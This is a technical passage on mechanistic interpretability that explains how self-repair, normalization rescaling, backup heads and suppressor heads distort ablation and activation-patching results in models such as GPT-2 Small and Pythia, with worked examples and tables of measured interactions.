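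$$E_j = c_j - \sum_{i \text{ after } j} (c_i' - c_i) - N, \qquad N = \left(\frac{\rho}{\rho'} - 1\right) \sum_i c_i',$$

with $c_j' = 0$ as before.

Suppose the right token's logit is 12, a last-layer head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes $\rho/\rho'$ equal to 1.02. If the scale stayed at its clean value, the logit would fall to 11.5, but the model computes 11.5 × 1.02, or 11.73. The effect of removing the head is therefore 0.27, so nearly half of the lost contribution appears to return even though no component responded to the removal.

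Using a logit difference reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the normalization term depends on the size of the remaining output, and a logit difference is often smaller than a raw logit. If the same head contributes 0.5 to a logit difference of 3, removing it lowers the difference to 2.5 × 1.02, or 2.55, so the effect is 0.45. When the remaining output is negative, the term increases the effect, as in the earlier example where a smaller scale raised it from 10 to 11.5.

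How often the scale falls depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda ablated a last-layer head of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where it contributed most. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it.

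Rushing and Nanda's best-known figure is that normalization accounts for about 30% of self-repair. To calculate it, they divided the normalization term by the head's contribution on each token, limited the result to between 0% and 100%, and averaged. This gives a share of the head's contribution, although elsewhere they describe it as a share of the self-repair. If self-repair restores half of a contribution, 30% of the contribution is 60% of the repair. The average also depends on the limits, because the uncapped ratios were too extreme to interpret. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise estimate.

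*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares each GPT-2 Small head's contribution with its true direct effect, which is the change in the correct token's logit when only the head's direct path is removed. No other component's output can change in this test, yet the two numbers differed by an average of 49% of the true direct effect. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without layer normalization, the difference was zero. The comparison uses raw logits, for which the normalization term tends to be largest.

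The most direct check is to repeat the ablation with the final scale frozen at its clean value. An analyst can also record both scales, set aside any constant bias, and multiply the ablated output by $\rho'/\rho$. Any remaining gap between contribution and effect must come from later components. Normalization may still cause some of it, because every later layer normalizes its own input and an ablation changes those scales too. On the IOI task, Gong and colleagues found that freezing normalization made the backup heads stand out more, so rescaling does not explain the heads' response.

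There is also a limit to what rescaling can explain. If only the final scale changes, every later component's influence on the output is multiplied by the same positive factor, $\rho/\rho'$, so no component can change from opposing the output to supporting it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, applied this test to three models that judged statements true or false. They replaced the activations of one or two important neurons with values from a matched statement of the opposite kind, or pushed them further in that direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, one later neuron's effect on the verdict for true statements went from −2.86 to +4.08 under the strongest intervention. For the three later neurons they examined in detail, one from each model, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response.

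That low figure doesn't apply to ordinary ablations. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a write with a different value instead of deleting it, so the residual stream did not have to shrink, and in several cases it grew. They recommend freezing the scale in any experiment that deletes a component.

### Measuring every term at once

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) applied the full identity to the IOI task in six Pythia models. In each model, they removed enough of the heads that copy the right name to take away about 0.8 logits of contribution. They then measured how much two copy-suppression heads, all other heads, the MLP layers and the final normalization each restored. The table gives averages over 2,000 prompts, in logits. The effect equals the removed contribution minus the sum of the four middle columns, apart from rounding.

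| Pythia model | Removed contribution | Copy-suppression heads | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalization | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
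| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

In the three smallest models, the effect was slightly negative, so removing heads that support the right name slightly increased the model's preference for that name. In the three largest, the output lost more than half of the removed contribution. Effects measured in a small model may therefore understate how much a larger model would lose from a similar removal.

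Different mechanisms can also repair the same loss. Reduced suppression accounts for most of the repair at 410M but none at 1B or 1.4B, where other heads account for nearly all of it. Normalization restores between 1% and 15% of the removed contribution, less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, as expected for a logit difference.

The column for other heads can include more than backup. Gupta and colleagues chose the two copy-suppression heads in each model mainly from the model's weights, so if a third negative head became less negative, the change would count under "other heads". The column is also a net sum. At 12B, it takes 34 heads to cover 90% of the positive responses, compared with one head at 1B. The 12B model's net response may be small partly because larger rises and falls cancel. Gupta and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

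Reduced suppression can restore at most what a negative head was subtracting, unless the head starts to support the answer. In the clean run, the copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the 410M model, a quarter of the total logit difference, and 0.2 logits in the 12B model, about 5% of the total.

Contribution and effect also differ when heads are degraded rather than deleted. In a separate experiment on the 410M model, Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten such heads very coarsely. The heads' contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

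### What a small effect leaves open

Suppose an ablation at a fixed scale has an effect of 0.3. At least three explanations fit this result.

| Explanation | Component's contribution | Later component, before and after | Clean output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor component | 0.3 | 0, then 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cancelled component | 1 | −0.7, then 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Backed-up component | 1 | 0, then 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |

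The clean contribution separates the minor component from the other two. To tell cancellation from backup, the analyst also needs the later components' contributions in both runs. A negative contribution that shrinks towards zero suggests cancellation, while a contribution near zero that grows suggests backup. A head that moves from −0.3 to +0.4 shows some of both. Confirming that a negative contribution depends on the component it opposes requires a test on both components.

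McGrath and colleagues describe the two extremes with a toy model whose output is $x$ plus a response to $x$. If the response is always $-x$, the output is always zero. If the response is zero in the intact model but replaces $x$ when $x is removed, the output keeps its original value. Ablating $x$ has no effect in either case, although the response cancels $x$ completely in the first and $x$ produces the intact model's entire output in the second.

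Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large contribution, whose removal is fully repaired, is irrelevant or is important but compensated for. They think this question matters less for finding circuits, where an analyst only has to decide which components to include. Their reason is that a few components are usually far more important than the rest and would still stand out after partial repair. This argument is reasonable for ordinary text, where repair is usually incomplete, but it is weaker, as they acknowledge, for narrow tasks such as IOI, where removing all three name movers did little damage.

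Backup components are even harder to detect, since both their contribution and their effect can be zero in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a model can contain a dormant backup and an irrelevant component with the same activation, output gradient and single-ablation effect, so no score built from those three measurements can tell them apart. The difference appears only when the analyst ablates each one after removing the component that the backup replaces.

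## Removing two components: telling coupled from independent opposition

A single ablation can't show whether a component's effect is small because another component cancels it or replaces it. Ablating the two components separately and then together usually distinguishes these cases. The same three ablations show whether an opposing component writes the same output when the component it opposes is removed.

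### Three cases with the same writer

Let $E(A)$ and $E(B)$ be the effects of ablating components $A$ and $B$ separately, and $E(A,B)$ the effect of ablating both. Their interaction is

$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B),$$

which is zero when the separate effects add up.

Suppose a component, the writer, contributes +10 to the logit difference. A coupled opponent contributes −7 because it reads the writer's output. An independent opponent contributes −7 whatever the writer does. A silent backup contributes nothing in the intact model and +7 when the writer is removed. The table pairs the writer with each of these three components, at a fixed normalization scale.

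| Second component | Clean output | Writer's effect | Second component's effect | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled opponent | 3 | 3 | −7 | 3 | +7 |
| Independent opponent | 3 | 10 | −7 | 3 | 0 |
| Silent backup | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 | +7 |

The joint effect is 3 for both kinds of opponent, so ablating the pair together hides the opposition and doesn't show which kind it is. The interaction is +7 for both the coupled opponent and the backup, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two single effects and the joint effect together identify each case.

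The order of removal also matters. After the coupled opponent is removed, ablating the writer takes the output from 10 to 0, so the writer's effect again equals its contribution of 10. In general, $A$'s effect after $B$'s removal is $E(A,B) - E(B)$. The writer's effect is also 10 after the silent backup is removed, so this order doesn't show whether a coupled opponent or a backup had been reducing it. Removing the writer first distinguishes them, because the second component's effect is then 0 for the coupled opponent, −7 for the independent opponent and +7 for the backup.

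A small model explains the pattern. Let the writer add $w$ directly, and let the second component write $b + c$, where $c$ is its response to the writer and disappears with it. Then

$$E(A) = w + c, \qquad E(B) = b + c, \qquad E(A,B) = w + b + c, \qquad I(A,B) = -c.$$

The three measurements determine the three unknowns. The coupled opponent has $b = 0$ and $c = -7$, and the backup has $b = 7$ and $c = -7$. They respond to the writer in the same way and differ only in what they write without it. A component can also combine coupled and independent opposition. With $b = -2$ and $c = -5$, the individual effects are 5 and −7, the joint effect is 3 and the interaction is +5, so five sevenths of the opposition is coupled.

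The output measure can create interactions unrelated to coupling. Suppose two unrelated components each add 3 nats to the logit difference between two candidate tokens, for a total of 6. Their interaction is zero in nats, but it is 41 percentage points when measured by the correct token's probability, because removing one component lowers that probability by 4.5 points and removing both lowers it by 50. The final normalization has a smaller effect of the same kind. If removing the writer enlarges what remains by a quarter, and removing the independent opponent enlarges it by a tenth, their interaction becomes −0.75 instead of 0. An analyst should therefore measure interactions on a logit difference and freeze the normalization scale where possible.

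### Measured examples of each case

Published ablations include an example close to each row of the table. In Wang's experiment on Pythia-410M, ablating the writers and the cancellers together changed nothing, which is close to independent opposition. The other two examples come from *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026), which mean-ablates whole groups of heads on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. The last column is the joint effect minus the first group's effect.

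| First group | Second group | First group's effect | Second group's effect | Joint effect | Interaction | Second group's effect once the first is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M writers | Cancellers | 0.25 | −0.29 | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.25 |
| IOI name movers | Negative name movers | 0.30 | −2.27 | −0.14 | +1.83 | −0.44 |
| IOI name movers | Backup name movers | 0.46 | 0.35 | 1.87 | +1.06 | 1.41 |

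Removing the writers in Pythia-410M only slightly weakens the cancellers' opposition to the right label. On the IOI task, by contrast, removing the name movers eliminates about four fifths of the negative heads' opposition. Removing the negative heads first raises the name movers' effect from 0.30 to 2.13, much as removing the coupled opponent raised the writer's effect from 3 to 10. These five heads have the largest direct influence on the answer, yet ablating them all together changes the logit difference by only 0.14.

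The row for the negative heads averages over eight combinations of wording and name order, while the row for the backup heads comes from one prompt template, so their sizes are not strictly comparable. But when Erramilli measured both interactions under all eight conditions, the interaction with the negative heads was larger in every condition, with both mean and zero ablation. Reduced suppression is therefore at least as important as backup in explaining why the name movers' joint effect is so small on the IOI task.

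Coupled opposition also produces the excess damage from joint ablation that is commonly taken as a sign of redundancy. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) makes this inference after mean-ablating five induction heads, the other heads in their group, and then the whole group. Ablating the whole group does far more damage than ablating the two parts separately. Redundancy is the better explanation only if neither part has a negative effect when ablated separately.

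Erramilli also tested whether interactions help predict new ablations. On one prompt template, Erramilli ablated 239 subsets of these heads and fitted a model in which each group's effect depends only on how many of its heads are ablated. On subsets left out of the fit, the model's average error was 0.386 logits. Adding an interaction term between the name movers and negative heads reduced the error to 0.259, while one between the name movers and backup heads reduced it only to 0.377. The backup term may help so little because backup matters most when nearly all the name movers are ablated, which happens in only some of the subsets.

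### Patching the clean run and patching the corrupted run

Every effect so far has been a change to the clean run, but an analyst can also start from a corrupted run, whose prompt differs in some relevant detail such as the names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes copying activations in both directions. Noising, which is resample ablation, puts a component's corrupted output into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts the component's clean output into the corrupted run and tests whether the behaviour returns.

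Noising and denoising can give opposite results. If a behaviour needs both $A$ and $B$, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either component is enough, noising one has no visible effect, but denoising either restores the behaviour. If the behaviour is scored as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the interaction between the two ablations is −1 when the behaviour needs both components and +1 when one is enough.

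Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the exact difference between the two measurements. They call the result of denoising the pure indirect effect, or PIE, and the result of noising the natural indirect effect, or NIE. Then

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT},$$

$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{noised}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}},$$

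where each $Y$ is the output of one run. INT measures how much a component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. It equals *minus* the pairwise interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it, meaning the earlier residual stream and, for a head, the other heads in its layer. A negative INT therefore corresponds to a positive interaction in the tables above.

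They measured all three quantities for every head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the sentence template but used three unrelated names.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |
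| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | +0.021 | −0.828 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |

Patching L9H9's clean output into a corrupted run adds more than 2.5 logits to the preference for the right name, but removing it from the clean run lowers that preference by only 0.294. L9H6 is a name mover, but its effect in the clean run is negative, so an analyst who ranked heads by that effect would conclude that it harms the task. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports a similar result with mean ablation. Single-head patching barely detects L9H9 and L10H0, but both have substantial effects in combination with other heads.

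Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pattern in the name movers "backup compensation", but coupled opposition can also produce it. When L9H9's clean output enters a corrupted run, the model predicts "Mary", but "Mary" isn't in the prompt, so the negative heads have no copy of it to attend to. In the clean run they suppress "Mary", but less so once L9H9 is removed. Backup heads would also make up part of the loss in the clean run. L9H9's INT of −2.281 can therefore contain any mixture of reduced suppression and backup.

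### When INT is small

INT depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component and the rest of the model, and on how nonlinear the later layers are. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\Psi$ the function from the residual stream at that point to the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

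$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi \rVert .$$

Here $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the region between the four runs, and the maximum covers the same region. If the later layers act as a linear map plus a constant in that region, these derivatives are zero, and so is INT. INT is also zero if either the component or its bypass doesn't change.

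The choice of corrupted prompt therefore affects how much noising and denoising disagree. In GPT-2 Small, the two rankings of heads correlate at 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task whose prompts differ in one word. On the IOI task, they correlate at 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swaps the two names and at 0.509 when it uses three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with unrelated names is only 0.15. Close agreement between the two methods may only mean that the prompts are very similar.

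The bound also implies that INT can miss coupled opposition completely. In the earlier example, one component adds $x$ and a later one adds $-0.7x$ in response. The later layers are linear, so noising and denoising both give $0.3x$ for the early component, and INT is zero. But the pairwise interaction is $0.3x - 0.3x + 0.7x$, or $0.7x$, because ablating the opponent removes its response. L11H10 may be a real example, since its INT is almost zero although what it writes depends on what other heads predict. To find out what an opponent depends on, an analyst has to ablate it together with the component it opposes.

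### Which heads respond to the name movers

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran that test on the IOI task, measuring several heads' effects in the intact model and again after removing all three name movers.

| Head | Original group | INT | Effect in intact model | Effect without name movers | Interaction with name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | +0.365 | −1.25 | +0.27 | about +1.52 |
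| L11H2 | Backup name mover | +0.002 | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.596 |
| L10H2 | Backup name mover | −0.074 | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.260 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | −0.368 | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | Backup name mover | −0.146 | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | −0.100 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.009 |

When the name movers are removed, L10H7 stops opposing the right name, as a coupled opponent should, and supports it slightly, as Wang and colleagues had also observed. Coupling alone would bring its effect to zero. The extra 0.27 may come from suppression of the wrong name, because McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 attends almost equally to both names when it receives name-mover input from an unrelated sentence. Using a different intervention, Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that seven IOI heads that respond this way were already opposing the signal in the intact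 model.

L11H2 belongs to the backup group but opposes the correct name in the intact model. Removing the name movers raises its effect by 0.596. About 60% of that rise comes from the loss of this opposition, and the rest is new support. L10H2 is more like the silent backup in the first table, with a small positive effect that grows to 0.31.

Surprisingly, removing the name movers hardly changes the effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0. These are three of the four heads that Wang and colleagues thought most closely resembled name movers, and their negative INT values look like redundancy. They may still write more after the removal. Wang and colleagues chose the backup group by its direct influence on the output, while the effects here also include the responses of later components. If L10H10 writes more once the name movers are gone, but other heads compensate when it is removed too, its contribution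 would grow without increasing its effect. One experiment also replaced outputs with averages, while the other used the output on a single corrupted prompt.

The sizes of these interactions support the view that suppression is much of the reason removing the name movers has a small effect. L10H7's interaction with the name movers is about 1.52, while the interactions for all eight backup heads sum to 1.06, more than half of which comes from L11H2. This comparison is rough, because individual interactions need not add up to the interaction of the whole group, but it agrees with Erramilli's group ablations.

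### Interactions along a chain

The relation $I = -c$ also predicts the sign of the interaction when one component feeds another. If an early head supports the answer by supplying information to a later one, the later head's response $c$ is positive and the interaction is negative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of nine earlier heads that help detect and locate the repeated name. All 36 interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503. Removing both heads has a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, because removing either one already breaks the same chain.

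The same S-inhibition heads have positive interactions with both negative heads. Removing L8H6 halves L10H7's effect from −1.25 to −0.62 and L11H10's from −0.83 to −0.41. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers towards "Mary", and a stronger prediction of "Mary" gives the negative heads more to suppress. These pairs are coupled, at least partly through the name movers.

A positive interaction therefore doesn't establish that one component reads the other's output directly. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to test this. If patching only the direct path between the two components shrinks the second's opposition, that opposition depends on the direct connection.

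A chain can also contain overlap. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated pairs of early MLP layers in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing a year with a later one. Removing MLP 1 lowered the preference for later years by 0.374 logits, removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction is +0.216, the amount by which the joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects, so each layer partly makes up for the loss of the other. They do not oppose each other on this task, since removing either one lowers the preference. MLP 0, by contrast, has negative interactions with each of the next three layers.

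### Why removing all 144 heads costs less than removing 26

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads in GPT-2 Small by replacing each head's output at every position with its output on the corrupted prompt. Replacing all 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing all 144 lowered it less than replacing the 26 on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

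When every head's output is replaced with its output on the corrupted prompt, no information about the clean prompt's names can reach the last position. That position holds the same token in both prompts, so the model's output there is the same as on the corrupted prompt. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the model should have no preference between them on average. The drop of 3.68 is therefore roughly the model's entire preference for the right name.

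Replacing only the circuit heads goes past that neutral point and leaves "John", the wrong name, ahead by about 1.1 logits. The other 118 heads still run on the clean prompt. Replacing them while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they raise the correct name. Once the circuit heads have been replaced, replacing the other heads as well increases the logit difference by 1.08, so they were raising the wrong name. Their contribution therefore changes from +1.44 to −1.08, and this change of −2.52 is the interaction between the two groups.

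Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't identify which of the 118 heads are responsible. General name-copying heads are one possibility, because "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" only once. But the result shows that describing the 118 heads as supporting or opposing the right answer makes little sense without saying whether the circuit is present.

### Interactions as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against treating INT as contamination and ranking components by PIE instead, because PIE misses components whose effects depend on the rest of the clean computation. L5H5, the induction head in the earlier table, ranks second of 144 by its effect in the clean run but nineteenth by PIE. It helps locate a repeated name, which the corrupted prompt lacks. They argue that researchers should report INT as a diagnostic. A large value means that a component's measured importance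 depends on the prompts or on other components, so a ranking of single effects may miss part of the mechanism.

INT is practical for this purpose because, once the clean and corrupted runs are available, each component needs only two more runs per prompt pair. But the IOI results show its limits for finding interacting pairs. An analyst who looked for large INT values would examine L10H10, which doesn't respond to the name movers' removal, and skip L11H2, which responds strongly. INT is also positive for induction heads, which help the task, and for the negative heads, which hurt it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that INT can't replace searches over combinations. They could interpret its values on IOI partly because earlier work had sorted the heads into groups.

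Averages can also hide differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompts is larger than the magnitude of its mean. An average interaction of zero could therefore result from coupled opposition on some prompts and the reverse on others.

Testing every pair takes many measurements. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and Oskin's division of a similar model into 46,080 neurons and channels has about a billion pairs. Erramilli shows that far fewer measurements can be enough if few pairs interact. In an artificial system with 64 components, ablating many components at once and solving for the separate terms identified the interacting pairs with 64 to 72 measurements, instead of the 2,016 needed to test each pair. But that system had only four nonzero terms. Real models may not be as simple, since all 44 IOI pairs that combined an S-inhibition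 head with an earlier head or a negative head had interactions distinguishable from zero, although some were tiny.

An analyst who only wants to classify known opposition can test far fewer pairs. A coupled opponent has a negative contribution in the clean run, so the candidates are the components with large negative contributions there. The analyst ablates each candidate once alone and once together with the writer. Silent backups don't have large negative contributions in the clean run, so finding them requires a wider search. Gong and colleagues limit the computation this takes by ablating each remaining component twice, once in the intact model and once with a whole known set removed, and ranking the components by how much their effects grow.

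Removing single heads in pairs can miss an interaction that appears when a whole group is removed. L11H2's interaction with L9H9 alone is +0.008, because the other two name movers are still active, but it rises to +0.596 when all three name movers are removed. Testing groups in pairs can also miss interactions. After accounting for the separate effects and pairwise interactions of the name movers, negative heads and backup heads, Erramilli found a remaining three-way interaction of 0.32 logits with mean ablation and 0.60 with zero ablation.

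## Removing groups and holding the response fixed

When testing pairs is impractical, the analyst can test whole groups in two ways. The first is to remove a set of components and measure every remaining component again. The second is to remove the same set but freeze chosen later components, which means holding them at their clean outputs so that they can't respond to the removal.

The first procedure shows which components changed, and the second shows how much of the response each one accounted for. Their results can differ because components also respond to one another. Suppose a writer contributes +10, and a backup contributes nothing unless the writer is removed, in which case it contributes +5. A later suppressor subtracts 40% of their combined contribution.

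| Run | Writer | Backup | Suppressor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 0 | −4 | 6 |
| Writer removed | 0 | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Writer removed, backup frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writer removed, suppressor frozen | 0 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Writer removed, both frozen | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Let $m_S$ be the output after removing a set $S$, and $m_{S,X}$ the output when the analyst also freezes a set $X$. The part of the response that $X$ carried is $m_S - m_{S,X}$. In the example, the backup's contribution rises by 5, but freezing it lowers the output by only 3, because the suppressor then has nothing left to oppose. Freezing the suppressor lowers the output by 2. Freezing both lowers it by 7, more than the two separate drops combined, and leaves it 10 below its clean value, as if nothing had responded.

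Freezing a component also differs from ablating it after the removal. Once the writer is gone, ablating the suppressor raises the output from 3 to 5, so the suppressor looks harmful. Freezing it instead lowers the output from 3 to 1, because the suppressor's change in response to the removal had added 2 to the output.

### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation (CoAx), the method that Gong and colleagues use to search for silent backups, follows the first procedure. The analyst supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers, and the method ablates every other head $u$ with and without it. If $z_M$ is the vector of logits after ablating a set $M$, and $z_0$ the clean logits, the head's two effects are

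$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}},$$

and its score is the growth in their size:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \text{mean over prompts of } \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar v)^2 .$$

Here $p_t$ is the clean probability of token $t$, and $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ weighted by those probabilities. $\mathcal{E}$ is therefore the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the same probabilities. The method can be used without knowing the right answer.

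The ablation with $S$ removed is what exposes a perfectly silent backup. To prove that scores from the intact model can't do this, Gong and colleagues use a model whose logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[\,q + (1-q)\,a\,\right] w .$$

The primary set supplies $q$, which is 1 when the set is present and 0 when it is removed. The backup's activation is $a$, normally 1. When $q = 1$, the two terms in $a$ cancel, so the backup has no effect and zero gradient, just like a component with no connection to the output. When $q = 0$, the backup supplies all of $w$.

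They also show what the change in a head's effect contains. If $I$ denotes an interaction, defined for larger sets in the same way as for pairs, then

$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\}) .$$

With three name movers, this sum has seven terms: three pairwise interactions, three three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. Two ablations of $u$ give the sum without each term having to be measured separately, although terms of opposite sign can cancel in the sum. Scoring 141 heads this way took 283 passes over the prompts. A version that measured only the pairwise terms took 567 passes and was slightly worse at finding backups.

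### How well it finds the known backups

On the IOI task, removing the three name movers lowers the 2.57-logit margin by 0.28. Removing the eight documented backups as well lowers it by 1.30 in total, about twice the sum of the eleven separate effects.

Gong and colleagues measured how well each ranking separates those eight heads from the other 133. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5. CoAx scored 0.941. The best of four rankings computed only from the intact model, a gradient method called AtP\*, scored 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, scored 0.758. Most of the gain comes from comparing heads before and after the removal, since AtP\* reached 0.938 when it was computed in both states and subtracted.

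These figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because an AUC can be high even when the top of the list mixes backups with other heads. The eight highest-scoring heads include four documented backups, and the top twenty include about six. Some misses are unsurprising, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the name movers barely changes the effects of three of the eight documented backups.

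The evaluation could also be circular. Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the same three name movers, so a method that repeats this removal has an advantage. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set using only attention patterns, weights and contributions in the intact model. Three of its five heads were documented backups. CoAx separated this set from the other heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation, which makes circularity a much less likely explanation for its performance.

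The evidence outside this task is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of heads on three sets of prompts each and compared the scores with the damage from freezing each remaining head. The rank correlation was positive in eleven of the twelve cases but averaged only 0.12. In each of eight other models, removing the main induction heads together with the ten highest-scoring heads did more damage than removing them together with ten random heads. But using heads chosen by AtP\* in the intact model did about as much damage on average, so silent backups may matter less there than on IOI.

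### A relaxing suppressor can score below zero

CoAx ranks growth in the size of an effect, so it can miss a suppressor that weakens. In the earlier example, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 3, and the suppressor's shrinks from −4 to −2. The change in the squared effect gives the backup a score of 9 and the suppressor a score of −12, even though the suppressor's change recovered 2 units of the lost output.

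L10H7 is a real case where, in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, removing the name movers changes the head's effect on the logit difference from −1.25 to +0.27. The squared effect falls from 1.56 to 0.07, so the head would score about −1.49 on this measure, even though it takes part in self-repair. L11H2, which goes from −0.36 to +0.24, would also score below zero. But a head that begins to oppose the answer would score above zero, as a backup head would.

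Ranking heads by the rise in their direct contribution has the opposite weakness. It recovers the documented backups slightly better than CoAx, with an AUC of 0.971, but its top eight repeatedly include the suppressor L10H7. This happens because a head's contribution rises when a suppressor suppresses less, as well as when a backup starts writing. With either ranking, the analyst therefore has to check the sign of each head's effect before and after the removal.

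A search for backups alone could miss much of the response to removing the name movers. After the removal, the eight backups' summed contribution rose from +0.57 to +1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. Gong and colleagues don't divide the second rise further, but those 133 heads include both negative name movers, so reduced suppression is probably a good part of it. The backups already contributed +0.57 before the removal, so they aren't silent as a group, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that ablation generally releases opposition that was already present.

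### Freezing heads on the IOI task

Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers and froze different sets of eight heads at the last position. The loss is the further drop in the logit difference.

| How the eight frozen heads were chosen | Further loss | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Highest CoAx scores | 0.90 | 4 |
| Largest effect after the removal | 0.03 | 1 |
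| Most active together with the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |
| Highest AtP\* scores in the intact model | 1.36 | 0 |
| Random | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

The name movers had contributed 2.52 logits and removing them caused a loss of 0.28, so the rest of the model made up about 2.24. The documented backups accounted for 0.57 of this, roughly a quarter, which is only half of the 1.11 by which their contributions rose. As the first example shows, this can happen because suppressors have less to suppress when the backups can't respond, and so recover part of the loss.

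The AtP\* set carried more than twice as much as the documented backups without containing any of them. Freezing a negative head keeps its suppression at full strength after the name movers are removed, so freezing any set that includes one is likely to cause a large loss. This may explain the two largest values in the table. A larger loss shows that the model depended on those heads' changes, whether they started supporting the answer or stopped opposing it. Gong and colleagues caution that it doesn't mean the set is a better match to the backup group.

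### Freezing suppressors and backups separately

In their study of compression and model size, Gupta and colleagues treated suppressors and backups as separate groups. In six Pythia models, they removed heads that copy the right name, as described earlier, then froze the main responding heads, either alone or together with two copy-suppression heads. The main responding heads were the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the positive response from attention heads other than the suppressors. The table gives average effects on the logit difference.

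| Pythia model | Removed contribution | Backup heads frozen | Effect, nothing frozen | Effect, backups frozen | Effect, both groups frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 9 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 0.795 | 1 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 14 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 19 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 32 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 34 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

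(At 1.4B, freezing also reduced the removed contribution to 0.707. Gupta and colleagues had scaled down one target head instead of deleting it, and its remaining output changed.)

In the two smallest models, freezing both groups makes the effect of the removal almost equal to the removed contribution, so those few heads account for nearly all of the repair.

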